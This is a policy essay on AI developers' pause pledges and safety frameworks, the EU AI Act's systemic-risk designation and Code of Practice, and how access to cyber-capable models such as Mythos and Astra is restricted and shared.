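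Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that the February version also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, leaving the public no safer. In an example from Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

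If two developers are level and both follow this condition, neither pauses, however dangerous their models become, even though this is when a pause would matter most. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for this situation. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes him as saying that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A binding rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing within the countries that adopted it, but not the pressure from developers elsewhere.

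In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic were sometimes more cautious than this suggests. In August, OpenAI delayed Astra and paused part of its training, while Anthropic was close behind it or ahead of it on many tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that month that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By November, Anthropic was saying that it might hold a model back even to its own disadvantage. To improve security, it had also delayed the first phase of training for a recent model.

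OpenAI had good reason to rewrite its framework, because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But rewriting a limit while a model is approaching it weakens the limit, because the company knows which wording would let its product through. To its credit, OpenAI did classify Astra as Critical under the existing text. Requiring outside approval for changes, or a delay before they take effect, would protect against a less scrupulous choice.

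### What European law counts

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning the number of organisations that use a model. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Part of the definition is that harm from the model can spread at scale through products built on it, which is close to the idea of common-cause failure.

A model can enter this category in two ways. The Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the largest models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its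 number of registered users.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have had access to it. This settles only one of the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate it. The provider of a designated model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but designation doesn't cap the number of customers.

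The most capable models will usually be in the category already because of the computing power used to train them. The reach criterion therefore matters more for a smaller, cheaper model that has spread widely, such as one that thousands of firms use to process invoices. Counting those firms is useful because no single firm would have much reason to consider the risk of them all failing together.

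But the count is a crude measure of deployment scope. A model that 10,000 firms use to summarise meetings counts the same as one that 10,000 firms allow to make payments. A model used by 300 electricity suppliers would fall far below the threshold, as would Mythos Preview, with about 200 organisations worldwide. The annex doesn't explain how to count firms that use a model through another company's product, and a model that its developer keeps for internal use has no outside business users. The Commission could consider permissions and sectors under the other criteria or alongside them, but the presumption depends on the count alone.

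### How developers judge acceptable risk in Europe

The Act does not specify how much systemic risk is too much, but its Code of Practice gives developers a procedure for deciding this. Developers may sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they meet their duties.

For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and may also use the model's tendencies or an estimate of the probability of harm. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. The developer then explains which tiers it considers acceptable, adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Every signatory must assess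 four risks: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Suppose a developer accepts a model if it completes a simulated attack on a company network in fewer than 20% of attempts. The model succeeds in 14%. The developer expects users to build better tools around the model after release, which could raise its success rate by half, to 21%. With that margin included, the model fails the test and needs more protection before it goes on sale.

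This is a risk limit with a margin for error. Its weakness is that the developer chooses it. The developer could set the line at 30% instead, and if its next model passed every tier, it could define a higher one. The code requires developers to justify their choices to the EU's AI Office, which can question them. The procedure's most practical benefit may be that officials could compare several developers' limits for the same danger and see which company had set an unusually lenient one.

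The code also doesn't specify how the number of customers should count in the calculation. A developer could reasonably accept a 14% success rate for 50 vetted organisations and reject it for 5 million users. To do so, it would need to set a separate limit for each scope of release, much as Anthropic and OpenAI already do informally when they sell one version of a model and restrict another.

### Whether restriction favours large firms

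Selective access gives some organisations an advantage. Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview included several of the world's largest companies. Organisations then spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A small software firm outside the programme had to compete with larger rivals that could use a better tool to search their own products for flaws.

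The large firms' repairs to operating systems and browsers protect everyone, but a regional hospital also runs old software that no launch partner maintains. A published repair can even put the hospital at risk if it is slow to install the update, because attackers can study the change to find the original flaw.

Anthropic has tried to spread the benefit in other ways. In April it committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security. It later added $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, as announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos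 5.2 in November. These steps weaken the objection about cost more than the objection about who decides.

Delays in access can also hurt defenders. Defenders lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for the two weeks the models were off, while attackers could continue with whatever tools they had. Even when a model is available, its safeguards can block defenders. At launch, Astra refused to build working attacks for ordinary customers, but a defender without one may struggle to persuade a busy maintainer that a flaw is real.

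Restricting particular abilities takes less away from users than withholding a whole model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has more safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Most customers would hardly notice that difference, so the restrictions mainly affect people who work in security and biology, for whom quick and fair vetting matters.

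A head start for defenders is also temporary, so every month spent deciding who qualifies for access uses up part of the period in which restriction helps. Anthropic warned in April that such abilities would soon spread to other developers, and OpenAI classified Astra as Critical five months later.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run this kind of security work. If that body also decided who got access, it could publish its criteria and hear appeals, and it would have less reason to favour a developer's best customers. It would need enough staff to answer quickly, because a hospital that waits three months for approval remains exposed to flaws it could have found sooner.
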